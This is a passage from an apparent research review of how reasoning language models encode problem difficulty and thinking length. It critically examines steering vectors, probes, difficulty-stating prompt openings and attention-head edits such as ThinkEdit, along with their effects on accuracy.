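|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | 3,042 | 75.2% | 10,366 | 26.7% |
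| −0.015 | 3,392 | 80.0% | 10,911 | 32.1% |
| −0.01 | 3,313 | 81.8% | 10,459 | 34.8% |
| −0.005 | 3,478 | 83.6% | 10,751 | 38.8% |
| 0 | 3,457 | 82.8% | 11,050 | 39.0% |
| 0.005 | 3,485 | 83.4% | 10,775 | 38.8% |
| 0.01 | 3,530 | 84.0% | 10,889 | 37.1% |
| 0.015 | 3,703 | 84.9% | 11,554 | 42.5% |
| 0.02 | 3,654 | 84.5% | 11,623 | 41.7% |

The general trend matches the Qwen results, but the effect is weak. Across the whole range of strengths, thinking on MATH500 varies from 12% below the unsteered length to 7% above it. Thinking length also changes unevenly with strength. On AIME, strengths of 0.005 and 0.01 gave slightly shorter thinking than no steering. The cap of 16,384 tokens probably hides some of the change on AIME at the upper end, since the average is already above 11,000.

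On AIME, a strength of −0.01 shortened the thinking by 5% and lowered accuracy by about 4 points. A strength of −0.02 shortened the thinking by 6% but lowered accuracy by more than 12 points. The stronger push probably damages the reasoning in some way that the token count doesn't show, because if accuracy fell only from having less time to think, the two strengths should do similar harm. But the scores are noisy, and a model may lose the most important part of its chain even if the average length barely changes.

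### Changing the end-of-thinking logit

Sheng and colleagues propose that the vector works by making the end-of-thinking token more or less likely. To test this, they steered the models with strengths from −0.2 to 0.2 and read the logits at the opening thinking token, where the model chooses the first token of its chain. The logit of the end-of-thinking token fell as the strength rose from negative to positive. It changed much more than the logit of the token that ends the whole output, and much more than the average for 500 randomly chosen tokens.

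The comparison with other tokens matters because lowering every logit by the same amount would leave the probabilities unchanged. The end-of-thinking token's logit fell relative to those of typical tokens, so the vector makes that token less likely, at least at that position.

The model doesn't normally stop at the start of the chain, though. It has written nothing by then, and the end-of-thinking token is usually very unlikely whatever the strength, so halving a chance of one in a million has no practical effect on the length. The length depends on the logits after the model has reached a possible answer, when it could either close the chain or start another check. The end-of-thinking logit may stay lower throughout the chain, since the researchers add the vector at every position, but the measurement doesn't show this. Comparing the end-of-thinking token with randomly chosen tokens is also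 less informative than comparing it with the tokens the model would write if it carried on, such as "Wait".

The researchers interpret the change in the logit as a result of planning. They propose that the network sets the size of the vector while it reads the question, and that the vector then lowers the end-of-thinking logit, which leads to more tokens. They argue this because the vector exists before the chain begins, a probe at the same place predicts the chain's length, and adding the vector moves the logit in the expected direction. All three findings are consistent with a plan, but any vector that lowers this logit will lengthen the chain when added at every position. The logit result would therefore look the same if the network had no plan and the vector happened to point partly along the direction the final layer uses to score the end-of-thinking token.

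They also rescaled the end-of-thinking logit directly. This is a natural comparison for steering because it acts on the last step of the proposed causal chain without changing the activations. If the vector changed only this logit, rescaling it directly should give the same lengths and accuracy as steering.

Rescaling is a crude way to test this, because its effect depends on the logit at each position. Multiplying a logit of 10 by 0.9 lowers it by 1 and divides the token's odds by about 2.7, while a logit of 20 drops by 2 and the odds are divided by about 7.4. The same factor raises a logit of −10 to −9, which makes the token more likely. A single factor can therefore make stopping less likely near the end of the chain, where the logit is high, and more likely in the middle, where the logit may be negative. Adding a constant would at least change the odds by the same ratio everywhere.

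Even a cleaner version would leave open whether the unsteered model sets the length of its thinking in advance. Changing the logit makes the model continue past the point where it would have stopped but gives it nothing new to work on, so it may repeat itself or cast doubt on a correct answer. If steering raises accuracy more than a logit change that adds the same number of tokens, the vector must also affect how the model reasons. If the two do equally well, length alone may explain the gains. Either result would describe only the effect of intervening while the model is writing, as experiments that force thinking to end also do.

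### Whether the vector carries a plan

The pre-allocation vector has the mixing problem described above, because harder problems in MATH also take more thinking. Steering with it therefore can't show whether difficulty or length caused the effect. Sheng and colleagues also added the vector at every token position, not just at the opening thinking token, so a longer chain isn't evidence of a plan made in advance.

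The paper doesn't report steering with a random vector of the same size, so we can't say how much of the effect is specific to difficulty. The comparison with random tokens shows that the vector affects one logit more than others, but not that it has a larger effect than another vector would. A random vector added at every layer and position might also lengthen the model's thinking by disturbing it, for example by making it lose track of its work and check it again. The Qwen results make this less likely to be the full explanation, because negative strengths shortened the chains and positive ones lengthened them, and the effect of a general disturbance wouldn't obviously change direction with the sign.

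Gjølbye and colleagues included control directions when they steered along their length-free difficulty direction. They used the 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation, one of the models that Sheng and colleagues tested, and added the direction at one layer while the model was thinking about competitive programming problems. The strengths ranged from −3 to 3, measured in standard deviations of the natural variation along the direction. Average thinking length was 39,490 tokens at −3, 39,279 with no steering and 39,942 at 3. A random direction and a direction at right angles to the difficulty direction gave similar lengths, and every average was between about 38,000 and 41,000 tokens.

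The two results don't contradict each other, because the experiments differed in task, layers and direction. Gjølbye and colleagues used programming problems and steered a single layer with a direction whose length component had been removed, while Sheng and colleagues used mathematics and steered all layers with a direction that includes length. If the pre-allocation vector works mainly through its length component, the first experiment should find little effect and the second a large one, as they did. But the null result could also come from steering only one layer, where the network may undo the change or be unaffected by it. Removing the length component from the pre-allocation vector and adding the rest at every layer would separate these explanations.

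*Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) identified attention heads linked to difficulty and intervened on them in several models. Compared with intervening on random heads or heads of similar activation size, this made some models write more tokens and others fewer. When the study applied its difficulty probes to the MATH levels, the average predicted score rose from 2.33 at level 1 to 4.56 at level 5 for a Qwen model, but only from 3.26 to 3.85 for a DeepSeek model. The levels that define the pre-allocation vector may therefore be much easier to distinguish in some models' activations than in others'.

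Lugoloobi and Russell extended difficulty probing to newer open models, including Qwen-3 reasoning models, but no study covered here repeats Sheng and colleagues' procedure on a newer model. The evidence that the pre-allocation vector controls thinking length therefore comes from R1 distillations and QwQ-32B, all released in early 2025.

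## Making a problem seem easier or harder to the model

Sheng and colleagues treat their pre-allocation vector as a control on length. Other researchers have tried to change how hard a problem seems to the model while keeping the question the same. Some use a vector made from human success rates, and others start the model's reply with a sentence about how hard the question is. Under account A, changing how hard the problem seems should change how long the model thinks.

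### A direction made from human success rates

Lugoloobi and Russell trained probes on 60 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using questions from three parts of Easy2Hard-Bench. The difficulty scores for contest mathematics and Codeforces programming problems are based on how human contestants did, while the scores for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, are based on how often language models failed. They trained a separate probe for each layer and token position, using activations from the last few tokens of the prompt, after the question and before the model writes anything.

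Lugoloobi and Russell scored each probe by rank correlation, which is 1 if the probe puts the questions in the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the true one. The best probe reached 0.88 on contest mathematics, 0.81 on programming and 0.58 on GSM8K. They conclude that models represent how hard a question is for humans much better than how hard it is for other models.

Their comparison changes both the labels and the questions, because the human labels and the model labels belong to different datasets. GSM8K contains only grade-school problems, which may differ less in difficulty and so be harder to rank. A fairer test would train probes for both kinds of label on the same questions. MATH would suit this, since its problems have official levels and Gjølbye and colleagues have fitted model-derived scores to 500 of them.

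The probes for contest mathematics did almost equally well on every model, with correlations from 0.82 to 0.88. Lugoloobi and Russell fitted a power law to the gap between each correlation and 1. On this curve, a model with ten times as many parameters has a gap only about 10% smaller, which would raise a correlation of 0.85 to about 0.865. Training a model to reason at length also made little difference. The R1 distillation of the 8-billion-parameter Llama reached 0.871, compared with 0.860 for the ordinary Llama 3.1 of that size. At 32 billion parameters, the Qwen distillation reached 0.846 and the ordinary Qwen 0.850. Probes can therefore read difficulty about as well from models with no thinking phase as from reasoning models.

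### Steering a small mathematics model

Lugoloobi and Russell used the weights of a trained probe as the steering vector, so adding it raises the difficulty the probe predicts. They tested strengths from −3 (easier) to 3 (harder) on MATH500 with one model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The model writes step-by-step solutions but has no separate thinking phase, so the lengths here are for the whole output.

Steering towards "easier" made the model's outputs shorter and more often correct, with more Python code. Accuracy rose for questions of every predicted difficulty, and it rose most at a strength of −3. Steering towards "harder" made the outputs longer and lowered accuracy on medium and hard questions, except that accuracy on hard questions rose at a strength of 1.

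Like the pre-allocation vector, this one probably mixes length with difficulty, so the length results fit account B as well as account A. The increase in code suggests the vector also changes the style of the solution. Lugoloobi and Russell report no steering with a random vector of the same size and acknowledge that the effects may be specific to this model.

### When the extra length is repetition

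One of their examples shows what a longer output can consist of. The question gives some positive numbers that add up to 96, with squares that add up to 144 and cubes that add up to 216, and asks how many numbers there could be. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, 144² can't exceed 96 × 216. Both equal 20,736, which is possible only if all the numbers are the same. Each is then 144/96 = 1.5, so there are 96/1.5 = 64 of them.

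At a strength of −3, the model mentioned this inequality, proposed checking the result in Python and answered 64. At a strength of 3, it repeated the same word fragment until it hit the token limit and never gave an answer. The unsteered model did the same. Steering towards "easier" therefore prevented a failure that also occurred without steering, and the long output at 3 contains no more reasoning than the short one at −3.

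A few more such failures can greatly raise the average length. Suppose that normal solutions take 600 tokens and a model stuck in a loop runs to a limit of 3,000. If 10% of attempts loop, the average is 840 tokens. If steering raises the share to 30%, the average becomes 1,320, an increase of 57%, even though normal solutions are no longer than before. Lugoloobi and Russell's results therefore don't establish that making a problem seem harder leads to more thinking. To test that, we would need the average length of the attempts that ended normally.

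Reasoning models also get stuck in loops. In *Think How to Think*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that when the 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation was given MATH problems, 10.4% of all its answers and 59.5% of its wrong ones ended in repetition up to the token limit. Any intervention that changes how often a model gets stuck will therefore change its average answer length, even if it has no effect on the other answers.

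### Why the effect on accuracy runs the other way

Sheng and colleagues found nearly the opposite for accuracy, which usually fell when they steered towards "easier" and rose slightly when they steered towards "harder". The two studies agree on length, so something else must explain why their accuracy results differ.

The most obvious difference is in the models. Sheng and colleagues steered reasoning models, which write long chains of reasoning, check their work and usually finish. Shortening such a chain may remove checks that would have caught a mistake. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B checks its work less and, as in the example, sometimes fails before it reaches an answer, so a vector that prevents loops can improve its accuracy without improving its reasoning. Even the reasoning models lost accuracy when steering stopped them from finishing, as happened to Sheng and colleagues' smallest model when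 it had to predict the output of programs.

The vectors also differ. One is a difference in means between contest levels, and the other is the weights of a probe fitted to human success rates. The strengths aren't comparable either, because a strength of 3 multiplies one vector and a strength of 0.2 multiplies the other, which Sheng and colleagues add at every layer.

It also matters whether the unsteered model writes too much or too little for the question. *To Think or Not to Think: Allocating Reasoning Where It Helps* (2026) compared the lengths of many attempts at each question with the average length of correct attempts at that question. For questions that the model solved only some of the time, accuracy was highest at or slightly below that average and fell when attempts were longer or shorter. Accuracy stayed high on easy questions and low on the hardest ones at almost any length.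 On questions that a model solves only some of the time, the same vector could therefore help a model that tends to write too much and hurt one that tends to stop too soon.

DeepSeek made its smallest distilled model, one of those Sheng and colleagues steered, by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B further. Researchers could separate some of these explanations by steering both models along both vectors and comparing only the attempts that finish. If the effect on accuracy depended on the model and not on the vector, the label source would matter little.

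### The difficulty direction during reinforcement learning

Lugoloobi and Russell also tracked the probes while training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce text like its successful attempts. Their method, GRPO, scores each attempt against other attempts at the same problem. They trained on 8,890 MATH problems of level 3 or higher and saved the model after every step. Its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2% at step 43 of 67.

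At each saved step, they trained new probes on the contest mathematics and GSM8K questions. The probes for human-rated difficulty stayed as accurate as before or improved, particularly in the middle layers. The probes for model-derived difficulty got worse in the early and middle layers, by up to 50%.

They then asked whether the model did better on MATH500 at the training steps where a probe was more accurate. Because both accuracies could drift during training, they removed the linear trend from each before comparing them. Higher probe accuracy went with higher MATH500 accuracy for human-rated difficulty (slope 6.66), but with slightly lower MATH500 accuracy for model-derived difficulty (slope −0.63). They suggest that reinforcement learning strengthens the stable signal for human-rated difficulty and overwrites the noisy model-derived one.

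This evidence is weaker than the slopes suggest. The model's accuracy rose and then levelled off, and subtracting a straight-line trend from such a curve leaves a hump in the middle. If the probe's accuracy also rose and levelled off, it would leave a similar hump, and the two would correlate even if neither affected the other. Successive steps are also nearly the same model, so 67 steps carry much less information than 67 independent models would. Lugoloobi and Russell also trained this model only once, because they didn't have the memory to save every step of several runs.

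Another problem with the model-derived labels is that they record which GSM8K questions were hard for other language models, and they stay fixed while the trained model improves. The correlation could therefore fall because different questions are now hard for the trained model, even if it still represents their difficulty accurately. Researchers could test this by re-estimating difficulty at each step from the trained model's own failures.

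The training result also doesn't explain the steering result, though the paper links them because code became more common in both. A better probe means the activations separate hard questions from easy ones more clearly. Steering towards "easier" shifts the activations for all questions the same way, so it doesn't separate them any better.

### Saying that the question is simple

The wording of a prompt can also change how difficult a problem seems to the model. Liu and colleagues started by adding a reminder to the prompt: "Please think quickly if you find it easy. Otherwise, take your time." The table gives the average output length in tokens, without and with the reminder, for three R1 distillations built on Qwen models.

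| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1,057 → 906 | 2,857 → 2,726 | 10,570 → 10,209 |
| 14B | 584 → 606 | 2,306 → 2,297 | 9,900 → 10,408 |
| 32B | 717 → 663 | 2,357 → 2,198 | 9,605 → 9,445 |

The reminder had little effect. It shortened the output by 14% at best, and the 14-billion-parameter model wrote slightly more with it on two of the three sets.

Liu and colleagues think it failed partly because the models can't judge difficulty. They asked the 7-billion-parameter model to rate questions from 1 to 10 without solving them or thinking first, and grouped the ratings into categories such as easy, medium and hard. The model correctly rated only 14.9% of GSM8K questions as easy and 16.7% of AIME questions as hard, and it mostly chose medium. Yet in Lugoloobi and Russell's study, a probe on the same model ranked contest problems by difficulty with a correlation of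 0.84.

These two results measure different things. A model that rated every easy question 5 and every hard question 6 would order them perfectly and still call them all medium. The ratings also came from a model that had no chance to think. The table better shows how the model responds to difficulty. Without any reminder, it wrote ten times as much on the AIME as on GSM8K. The length of its output tracks difficulty even though its stated ratings barely do, so the length can't depend on the model being able to say how hard a question is.

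Liu and colleagues then wrote a judgment of the question's difficulty at the start of the model's reply. For easy questions, they used "This is a simple question, let's think quickly." For hard ones, they used "It seems difficult, let's think thoroughly." The model continued from these words as if it had written them. The researchers also tried the "simple" opening on hard questions and the "difficult" opening on easy ones.

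Both openings shortened the output far more than the reminder did, and the matched openings worked best. Placing the words at the start of the reply probably helped. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) found that text inserted early in a model's reasoning had more effect than text inserted in the middle or near the end.

The result is unsurprising for easy questions, since the matched opening calls for quick thinking. For hard questions, the matched opening calls for thorough thinking. If matched openings also worked best on hard questions, as Liu and colleagues' description implies, then calling a hard problem difficult saved more tokens than calling it simple. We would not expect this from either perceived difficulty or the instruction about speed. It may happen because a model that starts out expecting a simple problem makes mistakes and then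 uses many tokens to correct them.

The openings may also have changed whether the model thought at all. R1 distillations normally begin a reply with the token that opens their thinking, but Liu and colleagues' template puts the opening sentence first, so some replies may have gone straight to a solution. This would shorten them considerably. When they made the 7-billion-parameter model skip its thinking, its outputs on GSM8K fell from 1,057 tokens to 243. Counting thinking tokens separately from answer tokens would show whether the chains got shorter or disappeared.

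### Separating the statement from the instruction

Each opening contains a claim about the question ("simple") and an instruction about length ("let's think quickly"). A model that ignored the claim and followed the instruction would write less on any question, so the experiment can't show that perceived difficulty changes thinking length. We could test the claim and the instruction separately. The invented numbers below show what we would see if only one of them had an effect.

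| Opening words | Only the instruction matters | Only the claim matters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
| "This is a simple question." | 1,000 tokens | 600 tokens |
| "Let's think quickly." | 600 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
| Both | 600 tokens | 600 tokens |

Liu and colleagues tested only the combined sentence, and both columns predict the same result for it.

Even the claim on its own might change the chain's length for reasons other than the model's estimate of difficulty. In training text, short solutions often follow remarks such as "this is simple", so a model could write a short solution just by following that pattern. Researchers could check by running a difficulty probe before and after adding the sentence. If the chain got shorter but the probe's reading didn't change, the sentence would be acting in some other way. If the reading did change, they could patch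 it back to its old value and see whether the length returned to normal.

*AdaCtrl* (2025) comes closest to stating only a problem's difficulty. Its models start a reply with a bare tag, "[Easy]" or "[Hard]", and a user can supply the tag to set how long the model reasons. But the models learned what the tags mean from training designed to control length, so a shorter reply after "[Easy]" reflects that training, and any other word could have served as the tag. Researchers could still use the tags to test account A in a trained model by forcing the wrong tag and checking whether a difficulty probe's reading changes with it.

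Liu and colleagues also trained their models to write the opening sentences themselves. They took ordinary models' short answers to easy questions and reasoning models' long answers to hard questions, and put the matching opening sentence in front of each. They also trained the models to cut redundant checks and break out of loops. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model correctly classified over 90% of questions as easy or hard. On GSM8K, its outputs fell from an average of 1,057 tokens to 275, and its accuracy rose from 91.5% to 92.9%.

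Most of this saving did not depend on the sentence about difficulty. When Liu and colleagues left that sentence out but kept the rest of the training, outputs on GSM8K averaged 503 tokens, so about 70% of the saving remained. On MATH500, close to 90% remained. The models had learned from the examples to write short answers to easy questions without first labeling them as easy.

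## Editing attention heads tied to short thinking

The experiments described so far add a vector to a model's activations or words to its reply while it runs. Sun and colleagues instead edited the model's weights. They found the attention heads whose output points most strongly towards short thinking and changed those heads so that they can no longer write in that direction.

Sun and colleagues posted the work in March 2025 and published it that November at EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing. In the early version, they edit about 2% of the heads and report average accuracy gains of 2.43 points over all responses and 5.44 points among the shortest. In the published version, they edit about 4% of the heads and report gains of 3.34 and 6.39 points. In both, they report changing 0.1% of the model's parameters. All figures below come from the early version.

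### Short chains with wrong answers

Sun and colleagues found that R1 distillations are often less accurate when their chains of thought are short, even though easy questions need few steps and short chains should therefore usually end in the right answer. They computed the accuracy of all responses whose thinking was shorter than a cutoff, at increasing cutoffs, on GSM8K and on the level 5 problems of MATH. Accuracy tended to fall once chains passed about 2,000 tokens, as expected if longer chains belong to harder problems. But the responses below 2,000 tokens also scored below the overall average, by as much as about 20 points on level 5.

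Their results tables suggest that the problem is narrower than this. Very short chains seem to go wrong on some harder problems, but most short chains are fine. Across three models and five test sets, the shortest 5% of responses scored below the model's overall accuracy in 6 of 15 cases, and the shortest 20% did so in only 1. The worst result for the shortest 5% on level 5 came from the 8-billion-parameter Llama distillation, which scored 78.6% on those responses and 85.5% overall. On GSM8K, however, all three models did better on their shortest 5% than overall, with the Llama distillation scoring 88.9% compared with 82.3%.

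These comparisons also mix different questions. A question that is easy to misread may get both a short chain and a wrong answer, and a longer chain might not help. *Don't Overthink it* avoided this problem by comparing attempts at the same question, and found that shorter attempts were more accurate than longer ones.

### A length direction from grade-school problems

To find out how the models represent length, Sun and colleagues collected responses to 1,000 GSM8K training problems and made two groups, one with more than 1,000 thinking tokens per response and one with fewer than 100. They fed each question and its finished chain back into the model and recorded the residual stream at every layer, once after the attention heads and once after the MLP. They averaged the activations over each response's thinking tokens, then over the responses in each group. The length direction, v, is the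 long group's average minus the short group's, computed separately for each layer and recording point.

This direction comes from the chain of thought itself, whereas Sheng and colleagues read their vector before the chain begins. The direction therefore contains whatever distinguishes the text of long chains from that of short ones, so it can't show that the model plans a chain's length in advance. All the questions are grade-school problems, so the two groups probably differ less in difficulty than the MATH levels do, but the questions with long chains may still be harder.

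In one of the paper's examples, 20% of a class of 20 students take contemporary dance, 25% of the remainder take jazz, and the model must find what percentage take hip-hop, which is everyone else. When steered towards short thinking, the Llama distillation only listed the steps in its chain, such as finding 20% of the total. It did the arithmetic in the answer after the chain and correctly got 60%. When steered towards long thinking, it worked out the numbers at once (4, then 4, then 12 of 20), tried fractions, got a different result, found the mistake and confirmed 60% several more times. The direction therefore affects whether the chain does the calculation and how conversational it is, as well as how long it is.

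They steered R1 distillations with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters by adding v, multiplied by a strength from −0.08 to 0.08, at every layer. They tested the models on 200 GSM8K problems and 140 level 5 problems, 20 from each subject.

Thinking got longer as the steering strength rose, on both sets and in all three models. On GSM8K, steering towards longer thinking raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy by about 10 points and also helped the 14-billion-parameter model, but it lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy by about 10 points. The difference between two runs on 200 problems at about 80% accuracy has a standard error of about 4 points from chance alone. On level 5, longer thinking gave no clear gain, and very long thinking often did harm. Steering towards shorter thinking lowered accuracy on both sets.

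Sun and colleagues also steered one layer at a time on GSM8K, adding or subtracting the full vector v. Steering the middle layers changed length and accuracy the most, so they expected to find the heads responsible for short thinking there. Other researchers have built length directions differently, but Sun and colleagues then traced theirs to particular heads.

### Scoring the heads

A head computes a small vector, a, for each token. It then multiplies a by its output matrix, W, and adds the result, aW, to the residual stream. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, a has 128 numbers and W has 128 rows of 4,096 numbers each.

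To score a head, Sun and colleagues averaged aW over the thinking tokens of each short response, and then over all the short responses. They rescaled v to length 1 and took the dot product of this average with −v. For example, if v is (0.6, 0.8) and a head's average output is (−1, −2), the score is 1×0.6 + 2×0.8 = 2.2, so the head writes strongly towards short thinking. A head with an average output of (1, 2) would score −2.2.

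Only a few heads scored high, mostly in the middle layers. Sun and colleagues selected the top 2%, or about 20 of the 1,024 heads (32 layers of 32) in the 8-billion-parameter model.

The score uses only the short responses, which is a weakness. Suppose head P writes 2 units towards short thinking in every response, short or long, and head Q writes 1 unit towards short thinking in short responses and 1 unit towards long thinking in long ones. P scores 2 and Q scores 1, so the method prefers P, although only Q's output differs between short and long responses. To find the heads that carry a length signal, a better score would subtract each head's average over the long responses.

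### Removing the direction from the weights

The edit replaces W with

W(I − vvᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix and v has length 1. This projects v out of every row of W. For the row (1, 2) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 1×0.6 + 2×0.8 = 2.2. The edit subtracts 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.32, 1.76) and leaves (−0.32, 0.24). The new row has no component along v, since −0.32×0.6 + 0.24×0.8 = 0. Every output of the head is a combination of such rows, so the head can't write along v for any question.

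The edit removes the component along v whichever way it points, although Sun and colleagues describe it as removing the short-thinking component. If the head multiplies the original row by −1, it adds (−1, −2), which is 2.2 units towards short thinking, and if it multiplies the row by 1, it adds (1, 2), which is 2.2 units towards long thinking. After the edit, neither output has a component along v, so a head that usually shortens the thinking but sometimes lengthens it loses both effects.

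The other 98% of heads and all the MLPs can also still write along v after the edit, so the residual stream still has a component in that direction. Testing whether the model needs the length direction would require projecting it out everywhere, which ThinkEdit does not do.

Sun and colleagues present the edit as more precise than steering, because steering adds the same vector for every question. This advantage may be small. They chose heads with a large average output towards short thinking, so much of what the edit removes may also be the same for every question. Removing a constant push of 2.2 units towards short thinking is the same as steering 2.2 units away from it. They could have checked this by adding the edit's average effect to the unedited model as a fixed vector and comparing the two methods on the same questions.

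### Results of the edit

Sun and colleagues ran each model ten times on five test sets, with a limit of 16,384 thinking tokens. MMLU math is the elementary mathematics part of MMLU. The table gives percent accuracy before and after the edit.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU math | MATH level 1 | MATH level 5 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B | 90.80 → 93.50 | 95.08 → 96.53 | 96.32 → 96.50 | 90.25 → 91.15 | 91.48 → 91.78 |
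| Llama 8B | 82.26 → 88.97 | 96.01 → 96.08 | 93.46 → 94.12 | 85.49 → 85.91 | 87.26 → 87.60 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 79.15 → 83.34 | 68.52 → 86.24 | 93.00 → 93.89 | 75.48 → 74.94 | 82.22 → 82.74 |

The gains on GSM8K are solid, from 2.7 points for the largest model to 6.7 for the Llama distillation. The gains on level 5 and MATH500 are mostly too small to distinguish from chance. If the ranges beside each score in the paper are standard deviations over the ten runs, only one of these gains, the 14-billion-parameter model's on level 5, is more than twice its standard error.

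The reported gain of 2.43 points is the average of the 15 changes in the table, and nearly half of it comes from the smallest model's 17.7-point rise on MMLU math. Without this case, the average gain is 1.34 points. Sun and colleagues examined the smallest model's responses and found that, before the edit, it sometimes gave its own answer instead of choosing one of the options. The edit made it follow the multiple-choice format more often, which is useful but not obviously an improvement in reasoning.

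The next table gives the percent accuracy and average thinking length in tokens of the shortest responses on two of the sets, before and after the edit.

| Model and set | Accuracy, shortest 5% | Accuracy, shortest 20% | Tokens, shortest 5% | Tokens, shortest 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B, GSM8K | 96.3 → 96.6 | 92.9 → 96.1 | 77 → 95 | 99 → 120 |
| Qwen 14B, level 5 | 89.4 → 95.8 | 96.3 → 98.1 | 629 → 699 | 1,126 → 1,157 |
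| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 88.9 → 97.1 | 85.8 → 94.0 | 73 → 93 | 97 → 127 |
| Llama 8B, level 5 | 78.6 → 95.6 | 93.4 → 97.1 | 618 → 791 | 1,127 → 1,185 |
| Qwen 1.5B, GSM8K | 88.5 → 92.5 | 85.0 → 92.1 | 79 → 97 | 103 → 126 |
| Qwen 1.5B, level 5 | 91.5 → 93.8 | 95.7 → 95.8 | 805 → 818 | 1,314 → 1,214 |

The largest improvement here is the Llama distillation's 17-point gain in accuracy on the shortest 5% of level 5 responses. But the edit changes the responses, so the shortest 5% afterward may answer different questions. For example, if 2 of a model's 5 shortest responses are wrong, and the edit makes those two longer but leaves them wrong, two other responses replace them among the shortest five. If both are right, accuracy in the group rises from 60% to 100% although the model gets no more questions right. The Llama distillation's overall accuracy on level 5 rose by only 0.4 points, so some of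 the 17 points may come from changes in which responses are the shortest.

### Whether longer thinking explains the gains

The edit was meant to raise accuracy by preventing chains that are too short. Average thinking length over all responses rose by 3.5% for the 14-billion-parameter model and 3.6% for the 8-billion-parameter one, but fell by 6.7% for the smallest. The smallest model still became more accurate on four of the five sets, so the edit can help without lengthening the average chain.

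If the edit stopped a few chains from looping until the limit, the average length could also fall while most other chains grew. Counting the responses that reached the limit would show whether this happened.

On GSM8K, the edit seems to have changed how the models reason over a wide range of response lengths. If short chains were the main problem, most of the gain should come from the shortest responses. In the two tables, the shortest fifth of the Llama distillation's responses improved by 8.1 points, which accounts for about 1.6 points of the overall 6.7-point gain. For the other two models, the shortest fifth supplied about a quarter and a third of the gain. These shares are only a little higher than the 20% expected if the edit helped all responses equally, and the reshuffling described above makes them less certain.

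An example from level 5 suggests what the change might be. Three teams of four players shake hands, with each player shaking hands three times with every opponent and once with every teammate, and the question asks for the total number of handshakes. The unedited model wrote a short list of steps, miscounted the opponents and got 90 in its chain. It then reworked the problem in its answer, counted each handshake between teams twice and gave 306. The edited model also started badly, but it wrote conversationally and stopped to reconsider. It counted 48 handshakes for each of the three pairs of teams and added 18 within the teams to get 162, which is correct, then checked the total in two other ways. It used the extra tokens for the checking that found its mistake, so length and accuracy rose together in this case. But the edit may have worked by making the model less likely to start with a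 bare list of steps, and a better list might have been enough to get the right answer.

The results are only weak evidence about the link between difficulty and length. Under accounts A and B, removing the whole length signal should close the length gap between hard and easy questions. Sun and colleagues don't report average lengths for each set, but we can compare the shortest fifth of responses to level 1 and level 5 problems. The edit reduced the gap between these from 996 tokens to 908 in the Llama distillation, from 937 to 914 in the 14-billion-parameter model, and from 1,094 to 798 in the smallest model. Most of the gap remained, as we would expect under account C, but it would also remain under A or B if the unedited heads and the MLPs still carried the signal.

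The early version doesn't test editing randomly chosen heads or removing a random direction from the selected heads. Without these controls, we can't tell how much of the gain depends on the link to short thinking. A model that ignores the answer format might respond to many small disturbances. The next two groups of experiments on attention heads did include comparison heads, which often had effects as large as those of the chosen heads.

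### Heads that respond to difficulty

If an estimate of difficulty sets the thinking length, some part of the network must produce it. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, first posted in October 2025, looked for attention heads that do so. It trained a probe on activations at the last token of questions from DeepMath, a set of hard mathematics problems with human difficulty ratings. To score a head in the last layer, the study zeroed the output of every other head in that layer and projected the result onto the probe's direction. It averaged these projections over many problems rated 9 and many rated 3, then subtracted the easy average from the hard one. A positive score means that the head raises the probe's reading more for hard problems than for easy ones.

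Unlike ThinkEdit's score, this one compares the two groups, so a head whose output is the same for every question scores zero. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, heads 10 to 13 responded to easy problems and heads 7, 8, 16 and 23 to hard ones. In the R1 distillation of the same size, heads 10 to 13 responded to hard problems instead. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model had only one clear head of this kind.

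The study then tried to make problems look harder to the Qwen chat model by multiplying the output of the easy-problem heads by 0.1 and that of the hard-problem heads by 2. The probe's average reading rose from 2.7 to 3.8 for problems rated 3, and from 9.6 to 10.2 for problems rated 9. The opposite scaling lowered the readings. The paper calls this causal evidence that the heads perceive difficulty, but the result follows almost directly from the method. The heads contribute to the activations that the probe reads, and the study chose them because they affect its reading, so scaling them has to change it.

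A later check in the same paper used separate problems for choosing the heads and testing them, and trained a new probe for the test. It also scaled random heads and heads with similar activation size. The table gives the change in the new probe's reading.

| Heads scaled | Qwen chat model | R1 distillation | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards easier: chosen heads | −0.135 | −0.653 | −0.273 |
| Towards easier: similar size | −0.158 | +0.537 | −0.056 |
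| Towards easier: random | −0.370 | −0.073 | +0.010 |
| Towards harder: chosen heads | −0.045 | +0.379 | +0.003 |
| Towards harder: similar size | +0.064 | +0.833 | −0.030 |
| Towards harder: random | −0.139 | +0.039 | −0.082 |

The paper concludes that the controls had much weaker effects or moved the reading the wrong way. When the scaling was towards easier, that was true of the distillation and the Llama model, but in the Qwen chat model random heads lowered the reading nearly three times as much as the chosen ones. When the scaling was towards harder, control heads of similar size moved the distillation's reading more than twice as far as the chosen heads did, and the chosen heads hardly affected the Llama and Qwen chat models.

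The probe's predictions may also depend on other properties of the question. For the Qwen chat model, their rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.85, but it fell to 0.10 after the study controlled for the question's length, its topic and the model's uncertainty about its first word. With the same controls, the correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.43 for the R1 distillation and from 0.82 to 0.29 for Llama. Some of the difficulty heads may therefore respond to topic or question length.

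The study measured the length of the whole output, not just the thinking. Two of its three models have no thinking phase, and for the R1 distillation it doesn't separate the thinking from the answer. Account A predicts longer outputs when a problem seems harder. But when the study scaled the Qwen chat model's heads in the direction meant to make problems seem harder, average output length fell from 809 to 692 tokens on problems rated 3 and from 1,060 to 1,015 on problems rated 5. The paper suggests that the model gives up early on problems it finds hard.

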